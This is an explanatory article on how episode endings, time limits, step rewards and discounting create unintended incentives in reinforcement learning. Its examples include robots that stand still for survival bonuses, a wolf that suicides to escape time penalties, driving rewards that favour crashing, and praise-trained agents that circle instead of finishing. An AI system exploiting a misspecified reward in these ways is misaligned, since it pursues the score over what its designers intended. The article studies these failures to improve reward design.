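# How episode endings and time limits act as unintended rewards in reinforcement and imitation learning

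## How an episode ends, and why the ending has a value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a computer terminal, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In imitation learning, a related field, the agent learns from recordings of an expert, though several well-known methods turn those recordings into a reward and then train the agent in much the same way.

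Agents usually train in episodes, each of which is one run from a starting state to an end. An episode might be a game played until somebody wins, a walk that lasts until the robot falls, or an attempt at a programming task that lasts until the agent submits its work or runs out of turns. The environment then resets for the next episode. The ending can have a large effect on what the agent learns, because nothing that happens afterward counts toward that episode's score. Whether this helps or hurts the score depends on the rewards the agent would otherwise have collected. An agent that loses a point for every second of play may score best by dying quickly. If it gains a point every second instead, it may score best by never finishing.

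### Rewards, returns and value estimates

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, meaning the facts that affect what can happen next, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze might give it 10 points at the exit and subtract one point for each step. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

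Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually weighted less. If the rewards from some moment onward are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps shrinks a reward to about 37% of its face value. At γ = 1 there is no discounting and the return is a plain sum. One policy is better than another if its expected return is higher, and a policy is optimal if none is better. Only this ranking matters for what the task is. Two reward functions that put all policies in the same order define the same task, however different their numbers look.

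Many algorithms start learning from an episode before it finishes. They keep a value estimate for each state, which is a running estimate of the return from that state onward. They improve it by bootstrapping, which means using the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards not yet seen. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate for s towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is its current estimate for s′. If s′ is an ending, there are no further rewards to estimate, so the target is r alone, which in effect gives the ending a value of zero.

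### Two kinds of ending, and the zero that follows

An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination ends the task itself, so the agent can earn no further reward. Truncation is imposed from outside on a task that could have continued. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for a widely used library of training environments, lists success, failure and a falling robot as examples of termination. Its standard example of truncation is a practical time limit on a task that would otherwise run forever. A time limit that is part of the task, like the clock in a timed match, counts as termination, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains. Bootstrapping should normally continue at a truncation, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) explains at length.

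To make the value of termination explicit, theorists standardly treat it as entering an absorbing state, an imaginary state that repeats forever and gives zero reward at each step. An episode with rewards +1, +1, +1 becomes an endless one with rewards +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The added zeros don't change the return, with or without discounting, so ending the episode is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever.

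An agent that can end the episode is therefore choosing between a return of zero and the return it expects from continuing. If it expects −30, ending without a penalty gains it 30 points, and if it expects +30, ending loses it 30 points. A penalty for ending shifts this comparison but does not remove it. For example, a penalty of 5 for crashing will not deter an agent that expects to lose 30 by staying on the road. The expected return also depends on the agent's current skill, so early in training it may be much lower than what a competent policy would achieve.

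The value of zero after an episode ends is a convention, not necessarily a judgment that being finished, or dead, is worth exactly zero relative to the other rewards. In imitation learning, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) replaces this convention with a learned reward for the absorbing state.

### Adding a constant to every step

Because the value of ending stays at zero, moving all the other rewards up or down changes how attractive an ending is. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward of every step. Over an episode of T steps the return changes by

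c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

or simply by cT when γ = 1. If every episode has the same length, T is the same for every policy, so all of them gain the same amount and their ranking stays as it was. The same holds for a discounted task that never ends, where every policy gains c/(1 − γ).

When behaviour affects the length, however, it also affects the gain. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an episode of one step gains 1 point, an episode of 20 steps gains about 18.2, and an episode of 100 steps gains about 63.4. An episode that never ends gains 100. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) notes that if a large enough constant is subtracted from every reward, the best policy is to terminate as quickly as possible, and if a large enough constant is added, the best policy is to avoid termination. In the limiting case,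 every step gives the same nonzero reward and there are no other rewards. The task is then purely to make episodes long or short, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) observe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

Designers add such constants to encourage useful behavior. A step cost, a negative reward for every step the episode continues, discourages dawdling. A survival bonus, a positive reward for every step, encourages a robot to stay upright. Some algorithms also shift rewards automatically. Reward centering, for example, subtracts the average reward from each reward to make values easier to learn. De Asis and colleagues study this method, which researchers had used only for never-ending tasks because of the problem just described.

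### Crashing, arriving and stalling

In a small example, an agent drives towards a goal, and its rewards are not discounted. It can reach the goal, which takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 10. It can crash immediately, which takes 1 step and gives a reward of −5. Or it can stall, driving around harmlessly until a 100-step limit ends the episode. The designer also sets a reward for every step, and the returns are as follows.

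| Reward per step | Reach the goal | Crash | Stall | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −5 − 1 = −6 | −100 | Crash |
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 0 | Reach the goal |
| +1 | 10 + 20 = 30 | −5 + 1 = −4 | 100 | Stall |

The goal reward and crash penalty are the same in every row, but each step reward makes a different behaviour optimal. Reaching the goal is best when the step reward is between about −0.79 and +0.125. With discounting at γ = 0.99, crashing is still better than reaching the goal at −1 a step, with a return of −6 compared with about −9.9. Stalling is still better at +1 a step, with a return of about 63 compared with about 26.

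Even a step reward inside the safe range can mislead an agent that is still learning. At −0.5 a step, reaching the goal returns 0, crashing returns −5.5 and stalling returns −50, so reaching the goal is best. But an agent that has not yet found the goal can only compare crashing with stalling, and crashing is far better. It may settle into crashing early and then rarely drive long enough to find the goal.

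Changing the time limit can change the agent's best behaviour even if the reward function stays the same. At +1 a step, stalling for the full 100 steps returns 100, compared with 30 for reaching the goal. If someone cuts the limit to 25 steps, perhaps to save computing time, stalling returns only 25, so reaching the goal becomes the better choice.

Fixing the episode length removes the effect. Suppose every episode runs for 100 steps, and after a crash or an arrival the agent sits still and keeps receiving the step reward. At −1 a step, reaching the goal now returns −90, stalling −100 and crashing −105. At +1 a step, the returns are 110, 100 and 95. Reaching the goal gives the highest return in both cases, by the same margins as when the step reward is zero.

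Researchers call a reward misspecified when the policy that maximises it differs from the one the designer wanted. The driving example fits this definition, even though the reward for arriving, the penalty for crashing and the small penalty for wasted time each look sensible alone. The problem comes from how these numbers combine with the length of each behaviour and the zero reward after the episode ends, neither of which appears in the reward function. Someone who reviewed only the reward function could therefore easily approve it.

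### Discounting as a preference about time

A reward with no step cost and no survival bonus can still favour early or late endings, because discounting shrinks rewards that come later. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) compares two versions of a task that gives a reward of 1 for success at the end and 0 for anything else. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected return is γ^H times the probability of success, so the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to succeed. If the episode stops as soon as the outcome is clear, a success at step T has a return of γ^T, so quick successes count for more than slow ones.

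Discounting can make a less reliable policy score higher than a more reliable one. With γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time after 10 steps has an expected return of about 0.72, while one that succeeds 90% of the time after 40 steps has about 0.60. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on whether the designer cares about speed. Adalat and colleagues show that, for episodes of at most H steps, a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the gap between expected return and success probability at or below ξ. With a limit of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, that means a discount factor of about 0.9995. Setting γ = 1 removes the gap altogether, but it also removes the agent's incentive to finish sooner, because a success on the tenth step returns the same as one on the last possible step.

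When the only reward is a penalty for failing, discounting instead favors failing later. A robot that receives −1 when it falls and zero otherwise has a higher return the later it falls, because the discount shrinks the penalty more with each step. Without discounting, its return is −1 no matter when it falls.

### Which changes to a reward are safe

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every return by that number. Designers often want to add rewards that guide the agent, a practice known as reward shaping. This takes more care, and early attempts often went wrong. If the agent gets a bonus for entering a useful area and no penalty for leaving it, its best plan may be to go in and out indefinitely.

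Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state generally earns a bonus, and moving back brings a matching penalty. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward carries this guarantee. A step cost or survival bonus in a task of variable length therefore has no general guarantee, though it may be harmless in a particular case, as the range from −0.79 to +0.125 in the driving example shows.

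The guarantee has a condition that concerns endings. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an episode that runs from state s₀ to a final state s_N. Each potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once, on the following step, with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

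The term Φ(s₀) does no harm because the agent has no influence over where it starts, but γ^N Φ(s_N) can do harm because the agent's actions affect where and when the episode stops. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second only 10. At γ = 0.99, and starting from a state of potential zero, the shaped reward is 990 for the first state and 109.9 for the second. The agent will prefer the worse state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

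The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last step takes back any credit the agent has built up for reaching promising states. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but explains that this fails because the same misleading difference could occur in the states just before the end. The zero-potential condition also covers episodes that stop at a step limit. The state where the limit happens to fall needs a potential of zero in that episode, but can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. This adjustment is needed when returns count rewards only up to the limit. A learner that bootstraps at the limit from a correct value estimate for the shaped task does not need it, because that estimate already has the potential subtracted.

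The same condition explains why adding a constant c to every reward can go wrong in an episodic task. Müller and Kudenko note that this amounts to shaping with a constant potential, Φ = c/(γ − 1), which is safe in a task that never ends. In an episodic task, the potential has to drop to zero at the end, and a plain constant shift omits that drop. They point out that an earlier paper on reward shifts, by Sun and colleagues, left out the terminal condition.

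De Asis and colleagues derive how to subtract a constant b from the rewards without changing the task. Subtract b on ordinary steps and b/(1 − γ) on the step that enters a terminal state. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step requires a penalty of 100 on the final step, which is the discounted sum of the penalties the agent would have received from that step onward if they had continued forever in the absorbing state. Every episode's discounted return then falls by exactly 100, whatever its length, so the agent can't reduce the total penalty by ending early. The formula fails at γ = 1, where the final penalty would have to be infinite.

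A change that preserves the optimal policy can still make that policy harder to find. The final penalty applies to every ending, including the goal, and Müller and Kudenko warn that large terminal terms like this can steer an agent's early exploration away from all endings. Terms with the opposite sign can draw the agent to whichever ending it has already found. De Asis and colleagues did not see these problems in their tests. In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of −1 per step, their corrected centering learned much faster than the ordinary algorithm, and across a set of small video games and simulated robots, the tuned version never did worse than the ordinary one. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuning included how fast the shift adapts, and a shift that barely adapts leaves the ordinary algorithm almost unchanged.

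Safe shaping also preserves the original ranking when that ranking is bad. If the driving agent receives −1 per step, crashing remains its best policy under any potential that meets the terminal condition. Müller and Kudenko make the general point that the original reward must provide the incentive to finish at the goal rather than in another terminal state.

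## Walking robots and driving agents with hand-written rewards

Simulated walking robots are among the most common tests of reinforcement learning, and their reward usually includes a survival bonus. The best-known set runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and includes a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker2d, a four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. At each step, the robot gains points for moving forward, loses a few for effort and receives a fixed bonus if it hasn't fallen. The episode ends when the robot falls or reaches the time limit of 1,000 steps. The designer wants the robot to walk, but the robot gets the same bonus if it only stands.

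### Standing still for the survival bonus

The Humanoid's bonus is 5 points a step. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that a Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it falls forward at the very end, it gets slightly more than 5,000. Other researchers had set 2,500 or 5,280 as the return a learner had to reach on this task. Mania and colleagues did not think those thresholds meant much for walking, and used 6,000 instead.

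Their own learning method makes small random changes to a policy's weights, runs an episode with each change and another with its opposite, and moves the weights towards whatever scored better. With the bonus in place, it found policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. Standing still does not earn the highest reward, since their best Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 points. But a robot's first attempts at a stride usually end in a fall, and a fall at step 100 forfeits 900 bonuses, or 4,500 points. Almost any small change to a standing policy therefore lowers its score, so the policy is a local optimum, meaning that it scores better than those close to it but is not the best overall.

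Mania and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the bonus during training and adding it back only to score the finished policies. Policies trained this way scored more than 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest result reported at the time.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker in a different simulator, PyBullet, with the bonus set to 0, 1 or 5 points a step, and did ten runs for each value. They scored every policy without the bonus to keep the comparison fair. The default value of 1 did significantly better than the other two. With no bonus, the walker had great difficulty finding a basic gait and settled into falling forward, while with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step.

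The two results may differ because the teams trained their policies differently. Mania and colleagues trained policies that always respond to the same state with the same action, so a robot that has learned to stand keeps standing. They suggest that designers added survival bonuses to help policies with random actions, where the randomness keeps the robot moving despite the bonus. Reda and colleagues used TD3, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action during training. This explanation is plausible, but the simulators and the other reward terms also differed, and neither team isolated the cause.

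Reda and colleagues also compared policies that set the force at each joint with policies that set a target angle, which a simple controller then holds. Target angles made standing much easier to learn, because one constant set of angles keeps the robot upright and collecting the bonus. The two-legged walker got stuck standing more than the other robots. It stopped getting stuck when they started its episodes from a wider range of poses for the first 180,000 interactions and then returned to the normal start, without changing the reward. In a separate test, bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, also improved results, especially for robots that often reach the limit.

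### Falling to escape penalties

A penalty for each time step creates the opposite incentive. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, describes a game project that went viral on the Chinese web. In the game, a wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for each second without a catch. Running into a rock killed the wolf, which stopped the time penalty. Ten seconds without a catch lost the wolf as many points as hitting a rock, and after its initial training the wolf ran into the rock.

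One of the game's designers said the main problem was too little training, and that the wolf learned to catch sheep when training continued. The scoring is consistent with this explanation, since catching a sheep scores better than hitting the rock immediately if the chase takes less than about 110 seconds. The rock was therefore the better choice only for a wolf that could not yet hunt.

Legged robots start training in a similar position. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, produced a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and transferred their policies to a real robot. Their reward is the sum of nine terms. The main ones reward following a commanded velocity, and others penalise joint torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes in joint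 targets and collisions of the legs. The episode ends if the robot's body touches the ground. An untrained robot follows commands badly and moves jerkily, so its penalties can easily exceed its positive rewards, in which case it can raise its return by falling sooner.

The training code that Rudin and colleagues released prevents this by clipping the reward. If the terms for a step add up to a negative number, the step counts as zero, so ending an episode early can never raise its return. LeggedGym-Ex, a later framework built on that code, keeps the option under the name "only_positive_rewards", and its *legged robot config* documentation page lists it as on by default.

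When negative rewards are clipped to zero, the learner can't distinguish between bad steps. If a robot earns 0.5 points for following its command, the clipped reward is zero whether its penalties for that step total 0.6 or 6, so reducing them from 6 to 1 doesn't raise the reward. Clipping can also reverse the order of two behaviours. Two steps with totals of +1 and −5 sum to −4, but after clipping they sum to +1. Two smooth steps worth 0.4 each sum to only 0.8, so the rougher motion scores higher. Adding a constant to every step would preserve the differences between steps, but it would also act as a survival bonus and could again produce a robot that only stands.

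### Using the ending as a penalty

Losing all future reward is a severe penalty, and *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses it deliberately. The researchers worked with Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. Designers usually discourage excess torque with a penalty, whose size they have to tune against every other term in the reward. In CaT, a robot that exceeds a limit instead risks losing its future rewards. The simulation continues, and only the calculation of the return treats the episode as possibly over.

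For each limit i, let cᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds it, and let mᵢ be a running average of the largest recent excess. The probability of termination at that step is

δ = the largest value, over all limits, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

where pᵢ is the highest probability that limit i can produce. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. At δ = 0.25, a robot that expects 60 more points loses 15, while one that expects only 4 loses 1. The penalty therefore grows as the robot improves, without any adjustment by the designer. The method needs rewards that are never negative, since a robot expecting a negative return would gain by losing it.

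Most limits needed a gradual penalty. Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 over the course of training for the other limits. On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, the robot earned a return of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A robot trained with an existing method for learning under constraints earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When the researchers set pᵢ to 1 for every limit, or ended the episode at every violation, the robot earned nothing. They think this is because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its more than 60 limits, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

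They then ran the policies on a real robot over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The first version succeeded in 79.4% of attempts on average, but in only 42.5% when climbing stairs sideways, where it often did not walk. The second version also counted failing to follow the commanded velocity as a violation, so the robot risked losing future reward by not moving. This version succeeded in 85% of attempts at climbing the stairs sideways and 90.6% overall, but it exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the first.

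Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 handle falls in different ways. Some still penalize them. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) subtracts 4 points once, when a failure ends the episode, and clips each step's reward below at −50 instead of zero, so ordinary penalties keep their effect. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) treats falling as a constraint, checked on the last step of the episode with a target probability of zero, so there is no fall penalty to tune.

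Other designs change when the episode ends. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot that tilts more than 63° from upright has a 1% chance of termination at each step, which gives it about 100 steps on average to regain its balance. The same project found that with a reward for following the commanded speed, the robot moved too cautiously to make a crossing, so it added a bonus for forward speeds near the command. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains robots to place their feet on chosen contact points, ends the episode when the body touches something. It also ends the episode when the robot has made no progress to the next stage for 8 seconds, so the robot can't keep collecting rewards by standing still.

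If a task involves falling, ending the episode at a fall would prevent the robot from learning the task. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) lets the robot hit the ground and get up, and ends the episode only if its joints or body exceed a speed limit. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which teaches robots to fall softly into a chosen pose, adds a constant positive reward so that the agent receives positive rewards from the start of training.

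### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

An error in the balance between progress, time and failure matters more for a car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, usually with help from their authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns for a car that completes its trip, one that drives well until it crashes halfway, and one that stays parked. They considered it obvious that people would rank completing the trip first, staying parked second and crashing last. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

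Three of their estimates, with rewards summed without discounting, look like this:

| Published reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Navigating a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip therefore earns about 500 points and loses almost nothing beyond the points it would have earned on the second half. The roundabout reward also subtracts points at every step, so a parked car keeps losing them until its time runs out. These estimates depend on assumed speeds and distances, and one of the seven rewards comes from a racing game, where crashes matter less. But the gaps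 are so wide that different assumptions are unlikely to change the ranking.

Ranking the three drives correctly is not enough to make a reward safe, because a policy that sometimes crashes may still score better than one that never drives. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the crash rate at which the two are equal. If p is the probability of completing the trip, the condition is

return when parked = p × return when complete + (1 − p) × return when crashing

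For the intersection reward, each step lasts 0.2 seconds and costs 0.01 points, a collision costs 10 and success earns 1. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting out the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and returns −1. Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

That is about 5.06 successful trips for each crash. Including the half trip before the crash, the car drives 5.56 trips of roughly 20 metres each, or about 110 metres per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than staying parked. To lower this break-even rate to one crash per 1,000 kilometres, the collision penalty would have to be about 90,000 points instead of 10.

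The time limit affects this threshold too. The same paper allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. The car then loses 3 points by waiting, and if the other two returns stay the same, p falls to about 0.65 and the acceptable distance per crash to about 47 metres. A longer limit gives the car more time to wait for a safe gap, but it also makes a higher crash rate acceptable under the reward.

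Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed about once per kilometre was acceptable. Knox and colleagues found that this was 2,000 times a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

With a much larger collision penalty, an agent that still drives badly may learn, correctly, that it should not drive, and then never improve, much like the walkers that only stood. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They did not test either remedy.

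They also found that only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. Without all of these, a reader can't tell what the agent gains or loses by crashing. All eight teams that explained their reward design had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research paid too little attention to reward design.

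### When driving continues after a collision

A collision doesn't always end the task. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to race around an indoor track, with a separate controller that backed it away from the wall after each collision. The reward was the car's speed, minus a penalty that depended on its speed at impact. Most such systems treat a collision as termination, so the value target for the action that caused it contains no reward from later driving, even though the car is moving again within seconds. Honda and colleagues call the missing value a hidden collision penalty, because it discourages collisions without appearing in the reward function.

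Their method bootstraps from the state after recovery instead. If recovery takes n steps, the target for the action that caused the collision is

r + γ^(n+1) V(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the learned policy takes control again. The collision then costs the written penalty plus the time lost in recovery. On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, that delay should remove about 32% of the value of driving on, whereas treating the collision as termination removes all of it. The value of ordinary driving there was about 26 points, so the hidden penalty comes to roughly 18. The written penalty was at most 3 points at the track's speed limit. The hidden penalty is also larger when the car recovers faster, because less of the future value is then truly lost.

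Honda and colleagues compared this method with termination and with a version that treated recovery as instantaneous. They ended each test drive at the first collision or after 500 steps. The table gives the average return over five training runs and, in brackets, the share of drives that ended in a collision.

| Treatment of a collision in training | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
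|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Instant recovery | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| Recovery time counted | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |
| Recovery time counted, with reward centering | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |

With instant recovery, the written penalty was the only consequence of a collision, and the car drove too aggressively. More surprisingly, termination did not make the car too cautious, even though it acts as an extra penalty for collisions. Honda and colleagues found that the correct values under termination drop almost to zero just before a collision, and that the network estimating them smoothed out this drop, so it was least accurate where judging the danger mattered most. Counting the recovery time reduces the drop to about a third of the normal value, and the network learned this smaller drop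 more accurately.

But correcting the target alone did not improve the driving. Without reward centering (subtracting the average reward, as described earlier), the corrected version had a lower average return than termination on all three tracks. Centering alone also did worse than termination. With a different learning algorithm, the full method improved returns on two tracks but reduced them from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben.

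In 500-step drives on the real track, with recoveries allowed, the full method averaged a return of 68.3 and a speed of 2.0 metres per second, compared with 3.9 and 1.36 for termination. Honda and colleagues trained each method only once on the real track, and the full method's return varied widely between drives. The method also assumes the car can recover from every collision, which is reasonable for a small car on a track lined with duct hoses.

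## Agents trained on human praise that avoid the goal

A reward can also come from a person who watches the agent and presses one key to praise it and another to scold it. This lets people who can't program teach an agent a task. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found that agents trained this way often went round in circles collecting praise and never reached the goal if they gave a lot of weight to future rewards.

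### How praise makes circling pay

People training agents tend to praise more than they scold. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), cite a study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performs worst. In Knox and Stone's own data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than scolding and one gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than scolding.

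If an agent can return to where it started and receive more praise than scolding on the way, it can repeat the loop and collect the surplus each time. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the praise stops. The shaping method of Ng and colleagues avoids positive circuits by making rewards and penalties balance around any loop, but a person pressing keys has no reason to balance praise and scolding so exactly.

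For example, suppose an agent stands one step from the goal. Entering the goal earns 5 points and ends the episode. Stepping back costs 1 point, and stepping forward again earns 2, because the trainer is pleased that the agent has corrected itself. The agent gains 1 point every two steps by going back and forth. The return from doing so forever is

−1 + 2γ − γ² + 2γ³ − … = (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Enter the goal | Go back and forth |
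|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 5 | unlimited |

The trainer's feedback is the same in every row. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so the scolding for stepping back is enough to make it enter the goal. Above about γ = 0.91, the later praise outweighs both the scolding and the reward for finishing. At γ = 0.99 the trainer would have to give more than 49 points for reaching the goal, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

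Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all earlier projects using human feedback had discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, while researchers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was still discounted to about 13% of its value. Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER, used γ = 0. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and positive circuits could explain it.

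### Recorded praise and live trainers

Knox and Stone first tested the idea with recorded feedback. In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER agents to do this. For each trainer, Knox and Stone built a model that predicted the trainer's reward for any action and used it as the reward function for a new agent. They trained agents at 15 discount factors for 4,000 episodes each, with a limit of 400 steps per episode.

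At γ = 1, all 19 models produced agents that ended up never reaching the top within the limit, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Every model gave its agent more total reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the agents were succeeding at the objective they had been given. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were moving in circles.

These trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. For the second experiment, Knox and Stone therefore recruited live trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The trainers had to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each step lasted 0.8 seconds, and each key press gave +1 or −1. After a practice session, training continued until the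 agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

The agent learned to predict its trainer's feedback and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step. It therefore almost always followed the best policy given the feedback it had received, so poor planning can't explain its failures.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer one of five discount factors and had 42 trainers left after removing unusable sessions. Their paper charts the success rates without listing them, but the significance tests are consistent with these counts of trainers whose agents reached the water all five times: 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. Success rates were statistically significantly lower at 0.9 and 1 than at 0, but not at 0.7.

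At any given discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to scolding than those that did. Some trainers seem to have noticed that praise wasn't helping. At γ = 0.99 and 1, most trainers scolded more than they praised, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. But scolding more often did not reliably fix the problem. Knox and Stone found at least one positive circuit in the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who had mostly scolded.

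The experiment had seven to ten trainers per group, one small maze and sessions of at most four minutes, so it gives only a rough idea of how fast success declines. It also can't separate the discount factor's effect on the agent from its effect on the trainer, because the agent and trainer were responding to each other. The mountain car experiment does separate them, because its feedback was fixed, and it showed the same decline.

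### Letting the reward continue after the goal

One way to remove positive circuits, or loops of behavior that earn net positive reward, is to make all feedback negative, so that the agent loses less reward the sooner it finishes. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) rejects this because it works only if every ending is a good one. If the agent can also end the episode by failing, it will take whichever ending is nearer.

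They instead made the task continuing, a remedy they had introduced in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). When the agent reaches the goal, it moves to the start, and the rewards from its next trip count towards the same return. In the earlier example, suppose the start is 19 steps from the goal and the trainer gives 2 points for each correct step and 5 for the last one. At γ = 0.99, entering the goal and repeating the trip forever is worth about 217 points, while going back and forth is still worth about 49. The positive circuit still exists, but the full trip now earns an average of about 2.2 points per step, against 0.5 for the circuit. A loop that earned more per step than the full trip could still trap the agent.

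Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got their agent to the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. They had expected worse results at γ = 1, because the undiscounted sum of rewards in a task that never ends is usually infinite. The success rates at the four lower discount factors did not differ significantly. Praise was also no longer a handicap, since at discount factors up to 0.9 the more successful agents had received proportionally more of it.

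Those trainers took part at a different time from the ones in the 2012 experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The best evidence that the change itself helped comes from a later experiment, in which Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to the continuing or the episodic version of the task. They also added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was, and set γ to 0.99. The 15 trainers with the continuing version were far more likely to get their agent to the water ten times than the 16 with the episodic version (p < 0.0001).

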